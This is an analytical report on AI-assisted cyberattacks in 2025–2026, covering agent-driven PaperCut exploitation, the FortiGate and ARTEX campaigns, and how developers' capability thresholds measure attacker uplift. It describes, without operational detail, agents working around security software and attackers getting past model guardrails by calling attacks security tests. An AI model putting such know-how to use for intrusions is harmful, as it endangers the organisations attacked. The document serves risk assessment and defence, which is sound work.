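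Some defences worked against the agents much as they would have against people. Cloudflare's web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the server, stopped at least one attack. Security software on other servers blocked the attacker's tools and forced several revisions. The software didn't always end the attack, because the notes included a record of the obstacle and other approaches to try, but each revision gave the server's owner more time to respond.

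Days before this campaign, the first education customer to report a break-in to PaperCut detected the intruder quickly and isolated the machine almost immediately. This also preserved the logs that PaperCut used to begin reconstructing the exploit. Being able to repair its code in minutes doesn't help an AI system attack a server that the owner has disconnected.

The 12 networks that the attacker fully controlled had weaknesses beyond PaperCut. In some, the server held the credentials of a powerful account. Others lacked the patches for the 2021 Windows flaws. In the rest, PaperCut ran on the machine that controlled the whole network, or under an administrator's account, so breaking into the print server was nearly the same as taking over the network. The attacker had much more to do on networks without these weaknesses. However, the attacker never followed up on many of the 383 named organisations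 that kept control of their networks, so the absence of these weaknesses does not explain all of those cases.

### How far the two waves can be compared

The comparison is weakest on speed. In 2026, attackers knew from the advisory on the first day that a PaperCut flaw was being actively exploited. The March 2023 patch came with no such warning, and most attackers seem to have learned of the danger only in April. Public attention alone could therefore explain much of the difference between five weeks and a few days. watchTowr's intruder had already succeeded before the AI-assisted attacker began.

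The flaws also differed in how hard they were to exploit. In 2023 an attacker who got past the login could run commands through a built-in PaperCut feature. PaperCut describes the 2026 exploit as a complex, multi-stage chain, which gave it more places to fail on an unusual server. This might make AI look more useful in 2026 than it would have been in 2023, when an exploit had less to repair.

The victim counts can't be compared either. GreyNoise could count one attacker's victims because it saw that attacker's activity from the inside. Microsoft, CISA and the FBI described the groups that exploited the 2023 flaw but didn't count each group's victims this way, so nobody can say whether an operator without AI broke into 50 servers that spring or 500.

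The recorded harm was greater in 2023, when the attacks led to ransomware in schools. No extortion was known to have followed the AI-assisted campaign when GreyNoise and Blackpoint published their findings on 9 September, only a week after the last break-in. A notice from NCSC Ireland (2026), the country's cyber-security centre, listed ransomware use of the two flaws as "N/A" on 2 September, which was too early to mean much. Intruders seem to have set up lasting access to some servers. Horizon3's *PaperCut NG/MF Authentication Bypass and Unsafe Dynamic Class Loading Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists unexpected installations of AnyDesk, a remote-control program, among the signs of a break-in, but doesn't connect them with any particular attacker.

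Slow patching would have left many targets for a slower attacker too. Huntress was tracking about 2,500 PaperCut installations, and 47 per cent ran version 23 or older, for which PaperCut had released no patch. Their owners had to upgrade or take the server off the open internet. If they did neither, an attacker who spent two weeks writing the exploit by hand would have found the server just as vulnerable as it was on 31 August.

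## Which attackers gain, and how AI capability thresholds count the gain

Two or three experienced people could probably have run the PaperCut campaign without AI. Its operator may therefore have been an expert who used AI instead of paying colleagues, or a beginner who could not have started without it. The difference matters to AI developers because their safety policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Most of these thresholds depend on uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with AI beyond what they could do with existing tools.

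### The FortiGate operator

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, apparently with little skill, who worked alone or in a very small group, probably for money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, using at least two commercial AI services at every stage. The attacker also left attack plans, victims' settings and source code on a server that anybody could open, which gave Amazon's investigators an unusually close look at the operation.

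Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in FortiGate. The attacker looked for firewalls whose management page was open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. This worked where the owner used a weak password and required nothing else to log in. Mirai's operators did much the same in 2016 without AI. The 600 devices are therefore hardly evidence about exploiting known flaws, and AI may not have been essential to the break-ins.

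AI probably contributed more to the follow-up. A firewall's configuration file contains passwords and describes the network behind it. The attacker used AI to write scripts that decrypted and sorted these files, and a tool that surveyed each network and picked out the important servers. AI also produced step-by-step plans with estimated success rates. In several organisations the attacker took the complete database of passwords and went after the backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before they encrypt anything. AWS thinks an operation of this size would once have required a much larger and more skilled team.

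The attacker tried to exploit known flaws inside the victims' networks but mostly failed. According to the attacker's notes, owners had patched the software or closed the necessary port, or the flaw didn't affect their version of the operating system. According to the last note on one victim, the main targets had "no vulnerable exploitation vectors". Amazon rates the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker couldn't compile an exploit, work out why one had failed or improvise when a plan didn't fit, and moved on to easier victims.

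The PaperCut agents did this kind of diagnosis and repair about six months later. The models may have improved by then, or the PaperCut operator may have been a better programmer. The PaperCut operator also ran agents that tested their own work, whereas the FortiGate operator seems to have asked for plans and then carried them out. In early 2026, AI helped the FortiGate operator, a novice, exploit weak passwords on a large scale and then go further into some networks than most novices could, but it did not make the operator able to exploit known flaws on defended systems.

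### ARTEX and the people who use it

The FortiGate operator had to assemble a toolkit with AI's help. From July 2026, attackers could download one called ARTEX, which a GitHub user known as Autumn-27 had released as a free security-testing program. ARTEX connects to an AI model that the user chooses, gives the model a command line, and splits an intrusion into tasks for several agents, which keep a shared record of what they learn.

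According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, attacks with ARTEX began no later than August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI claims that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run several campaigns at once, which would mean it both saves labour and replaces skill. The known cases support the claim about labour much better.

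CrowdStrike, a security company, thinks one person in China was probably behind ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The attacks exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. That is a large breach for one person to carry out, but nobody has reported how skilled that person was.

Other users were professionals. Microsoft attributes an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports only that the attackers attempted to sign in to that many.

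CrowdStrike's best-documented case is Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group active since at least 2021. From 17 October 2026, it used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. CrowdStrike estimated that the group broke into about 140 of the targets, though it had only moderate confidence about some of them, and confirmed further activity after the break-in at nine, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). Follow-up may again have lagged behind access, or CrowdStrike may only have been unable to see inside most of the networks.

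CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that an intruder typing by hand manages up to 40 commands an hour, and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is nearly 38 times as many, but an agent may need dozens of commands to do what an expert does with one. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's more careful statement that ARTEX likely lets one operator use more techniques on more targets at once than they could by hand.

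People still made the important choices. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda's operator gave the agents written instructions at decision points. For a Greek government target, the operator supplied a file from 2022 containing keys that the owner had probably never replaced. A novice with the same software would not have had that file. But attackers of very different ability can look alike when the same program enters most of their commands, and iTnews summarises Rohit Nambiar, of Google's threat team, as calling the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids" (script kiddies).

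ARTEX can also be expensive to run. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens. Those alone would cost between $140 and $35,000 at the underground prices Google found. A spy would pay that for a foreign ministry's email, but a cryptominer who earns $5 from each machine would not pay even $140. Attacks this thorough therefore won't spread to every vulnerable server until they become far cheaper.

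Some attackers avoid paying for AI models by using stolen keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded a month-long campaign in which ARTEX agents stole companies' API keys for AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys. Here too, people set the order of countries to target, told the agents to prefer companies to personal projects and ruled out targets in mainland China. Google's incident responders have seen fraudulent charges from stolen AI access exceed $100,000 in a day, according to Help Net Security.

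### Loud attacks through open doors

Google's researchers say that these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) write that victims see the agents try password after password, probe every page they can reach and even label their own work with words such as "pentest". Both work at Wiz, a security company that cooperates with Google's threat team.

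The operator of a campaign that Wiz calls ARTEX-Harvester sent requests to one target from more than 220 internet addresses, so blocking addresses hardly helped. But the agents' behaviour was so conspicuous that Wiz's ordinary detection rules, which aren't specific to AI, caught it. An attacker gains from working quickly but conspicuously only if the attack finishes before somebody reads the alerts. A company with staff on duty at night may respond in time, but a small school probably won't.

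Only one of the well-documented AI campaigns of 2026, the PaperCut campaign, relied mainly on a newly patched flaw. ARTEX-Harvester's operator tried stolen cloud keys, public sign-up pages and storage that owners had left open. The successful break-in that McCarthy and Ramati describe in detail started with stolen credentials for a company's private code. The ConnectWise attackers used compromised application identities, and the FortiGate operator guessed passwords. Vapor Panda's agents did exploit a software flaw at a pharmaceutical company, but the Greek case began with old keys.

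The tools could still exploit flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google credits them with a "low barrier to entry" and "ease of integrating new exploits". Attackers who can use either a stolen password or an exploit will often choose the password, because it also works on patched systems. AI may therefore increase break-ins considerably but add little to the mass exploitation of known flaws.

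The FBI's alert contains one hint that AI affects breadth. ARTEX is particularly good at finding overlooked systems, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps and unmaintained old services. This fits the expectation that AI will make neglected targets worth attacking. However, many such systems are one of a kind, so their flaws never receive a CVE or an advisory. Finding them is therefore better evidence of AI examining individual targets than of AI turning advisories into exploits.

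A smaller campaign shows how much difference an agent makes after a break-in. Kaspersky, a security company, investigated attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which the intruders used CyberStrikeAI. They got in by hand through a compromised database server, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it secured its access and examined the machine in two minutes, then mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later it spread to other machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour, Help Net Security reports. The agent's part of the attack still took three or four days, presumably because it was waiting for people most of that time.

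Security companies say attacks of this kind are multiplying. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. McCarthy and Ramati report twenty more related incidents in three weeks and three times as many requests to Wiz's response team for help. These companies sell protection, and they had just learned to recognise ARTEX. We can't tell from their counts how many of the attackers would otherwise have attacked by hand.

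The public record probably also makes AI-assisted attackers look more careless than they are. ARTEX originally put its control page on the open internet by default, often with a default password, and many operators kept those settings. Researchers learned about the FortiGate operator, the PaperCut operator and exploit_agent because each had left a server open, so an expert who uses the same models on a secured server doesn't appear in these reports.

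### What attackers ask AI to do

Records of what people ask AI models avoid some of that bias, since even a careful attacker has to send the request to somebody's model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that attackers mostly used AI as other people do, for research and troubleshooting.

In one of Google's examples, APT45, a North Korean state group, sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws (CVEs) one after another and check whether published proofs of concept worked. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. A state group can do any one of these checks itself, so it gained the labour to do thousands. This is probably the clearest case of AI helping an already skilled attacker work on more flaws.

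The same report describes criminals who planned a mass exploitation campaign using a zero-day exploit that Google is highly confident they developed with AI. The exploit let them skip the second step of a two-step login, but they still needed each victim's password. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the campaign before it began. Google calls these criminals prominent, so they were probably not beginners either.

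Criminals' forum posts are less reliable. iTnews reports that in 2025 some criminals claimed on forums to have used HexStrike AI against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix equipment within hours. Forum users have reasons to exaggerate, such as having something to sell, and experienced attackers have little reason to explain their methods there.

Research from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which collects forum posts for study, is a better guide to where AI might help ordinary criminals. It found that running criminal services is dull work. If that is still true, AI should spread first as a cheap assistant for that work, long before most forum members use it to write exploits. The research predates today's models, so it supports this prediction but does not test it.

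Cisco Talos' *It's not personal, it's just business* explains why novices may gain less than they hope. AI lets them attempt tasks they couldn't do before, but it also produces false output that someone has to notice and correct. The FortiGate operator had this problem. Agents that test their own exploits reduce it, even for users who wouldn't have spotted the mistakes, but they can't as easily test whether a victim is worth the effort or whether the police are watching.

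Novices may also benefit indirectly. Klaas Meinke points out in SC Media that a skilled criminal could adapt CyberStrikeAI and sell the result privately to less technical ones. Exploit kits worked similarly, but their customers got a fixed set of exploits, while an AI framework can try something else when the first attempt fails.

### How developers define dangerous cyber ability

Three leading developers have each described the cyber abilities that worry them in their policies. They revise these policies often, so later versions may differ from the wording below.

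| Developer and version | What the wording covers | Would faster exploitation of unpatched systems count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 ("High" level) | A model that removes "bottlenecks to scaling" cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Probably, if it leads to many more victims |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Only if the total harm is very large |
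| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | The ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Doubtful, since such attacks are often neither |

OpenAI's phrase about bottlenecks fits mass exploitation best, though OpenAI doesn't specify whose bottleneck it means. A model that writes exploits in an hour would remove a bottleneck, in the strict sense, for a gang that had no exploit writer, but hardly for a gang that already had years' worth of victims to work through.

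The phrase "reasonably hardened targets" suggests the opposite. A server that is still unpatched four days after a fix comes out is not hardened against that flaw, even if its owner is careful in other respects. The FortiGate operator got into 600 devices and gave up on the hardened ones, so a model that only helped with such a campaign would not meet this part of the description. But attacks on hardened targets are only one of OpenAI's examples of removing a bottleneck. Another is the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. An agent that works from patches arguably both discovers and exploits such flaws, although "discovery" sounds more like a search for zero-days.

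OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", covers models that can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single broad instruction. This level leaves out known flaws almost entirely.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold that described this kind of attack almost exactly. It covered a model that could fully automate "opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". The broader 2025 wording uses severe harm as the criterion instead, which is sensible but makes the result depend on how much damage each break-in does. OpenAI's framework, for comparison, treats hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe. If each break-in cost its victim $1 million, it would take 100,000 victims to reach $100 billion. Code Red infected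 more machines than that but did far less harm to each.

Anthropic's description dates from a version in which cyber operations were a subject for further investigation, not a formal threshold. Its example is intrusions that are extensive and hard to detect. ARTEX intrusions can be extensive but are easy to detect, so a strict reader might exclude them, even where this didn't protect the victims.

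Anthropic's later data on misuse suggest that attackers' sophistication is a poor guide to risk. An AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in November 2025 received the highest risk score, yet the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk ones. The campaign stood out because an AI agent coordinated the work, and MITRE ATT&CK, the standard public catalogue of attack techniques, had no entry for that. Checking a model against a list of techniques could likewise miss the danger of a model that uses only familiar techniques but applies them to hundreds of victims at once.

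### Counting costs by stage

The Google DeepMind framework by Rodriguez and colleagues, which divides attacks into stages, also offers a way to measure such gains. The researchers started with more than 12,000 cases of attempted AI misuse from Google's threat team and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They then judged which stages of each kind cost attackers the most and looked for tests of AI ability at those stages. They aim to estimate each stage's cost with and without AI, then combine the differences into an estimate for the whole attack.

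The last step matters because a large saving at one stage can barely change the total. In the earlier invented example, an exploit costs $6,000 from an expert or $150 from an AI system, and follow-up costs $1,000 per victim without AI or $100 with it. The table keeps the number of victims fixed at 500 for the popular product and two for the obscure one.

| What AI does | Cost per victim, popular product | Cost per victim, obscure product |
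|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,012 | $4,000 |
| Writes the exploit | $1,000 | $1,075 |
| Does the follow-up | $112 | $3,100 |
| Both | $100 | $175 |

In early 2025, Google DeepMind used a tenfold reduction in the overall cost of a high-impact attack as a threshold. An AI system that made exploits 40 times cheaper would cut the cost of attacking the popular product by about 1 per cent and the obscure one by nearly three-quarters, neither of which is close to the 90 per cent cut the threshold requires. The reduction meets the threshold for both products only when AI does both jobs.

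The method is better than a single laboratory success rate because it measures what a success is worth to an attacker. But the average hides differences between attackers, since someone who can neither write an exploit nor afford one faces a complete barrier rather than a $6,000 cost. A cost per victim also leaves out how many victims become worth attacking. When the cost of follow-up falls to $100 in the example, the attacker can profitably pursue ten times as many owners of the popular product, while total spending hardly changes.

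### A fair baseline test

In September 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat team, said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to Cybersecurity Dive. If he is right, investigators studying live attacks will now struggle to find attackers without AI to compare with the rest.

Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes Amazon's analysis of an attack on a decoy server that offered tools the intruder could not have seen before. The intruder used one correctly within 348 milliseconds of reading its description, and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Amazon argues that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools, while a fixed script could have acted as quickly but not used tools it didn't know. It concludes, with moderate confidence,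 that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent.

That comparison identifies an agent but doesn't measure uplift, because real attackers without AI use people and scripts together. In a fair test, the same operators would attack two similar closed networks, once with a scanner, public exploits, Metasploit and a search engine, and once with the same tools plus an AI framework. Half would start with AI, so that practice didn't favour either condition. The test would report results separately for beginners, system administrators and professional testers, because an average over all three would hide which groups gain.

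The flaws should differ in how much help is already available for exploiting them. Some would have a Metasploit module, some an unreliable proof of concept, and some only an advisory and a patch that appeared after the model's training ended. The servers should have different systems and settings, and some should already be patched. Defenders should be able to disconnect a machine when they notice an attack, because otherwise the test would overrate tools that are easy to detect.

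The organisers would score speed by the time from the advisory to the first successful break-in, and breadth by the number of different flaws exploited and the share of vulnerable servers reached. They would score depth by the number of organisations in which the operator reaches something valuable, such as the backups. They would also have to record hours and spending, because an operator who uses $2,000 of tokens should be compared with one who can spend $2,000 on a helper or a private exploit.

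| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| AI makes no difference where a Metasploit module exists | Older automation was enough for those flaws |
| Beginners exploit advisory-only flaws with AI and never without it | AI replaces a skill they lacked |
| Professionals reach the same victims in a quarter of the time | AI saves labour |
| Everyone breaks into more servers, but reaches no more backups | Follow-up still limits the harm |

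Several of these could be true at once. The test would also leave out the risk of arrest and the need to persuade victims to pay. It would therefore measure what attackers could do, which may be much more than they would choose to do.

### Should saved labour count?

Almost everything useful to an attacker saves labour, including scanners, Metasploit and search engines. If any saving were enough to cross a capability threshold, the first models that wrote decent scripts would have crossed it, and developers would have had to restrict tools that defenders use for the same work. Defenders also have more of that work, because they must fix every exposed server, while an attacker needs only some of them.

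Restrictions might also achieve little. The FBI found that ARTEX users favour DeepSeek's models, which are cheap and show no obvious guardrails once the user describes the attack as a security test. Tighter rules at an American developer would mostly affect attackers who prefer that developer's models, as the FortiGate operator may have. The uplift could still be real even if safeguards don't work.

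The case for counting saved labour is that attackers usually use the time they save to attack more. If AI lets a gang follow up on ten times as many victims, ten times as many organisations suffer, even if nobody in the gang has learned anything new. APT45 used the time it saved to check thousands of exploits. OpenAI's framework allows for counting saved labour, because it treats an outcome as new if the same kind of attacker couldn't have produced it with older tools at the same scale and cost. On that reading, developers can't dismiss a gain just because an expert with unlimited time could have matched it.

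Both arguments are right about part of the problem, and a better measure would separate them. Hours saved are a poor measure, since an attacker may save a hundred hours on a step that never limited the attack. A better measure is the number of organisations that one operator can seriously harm in a week. The PaperCut operator would score highly for break-ins and much lower for networks fully controlled, and the FortiGate operator would score considerably without having exploited any flaw in the firewalls.
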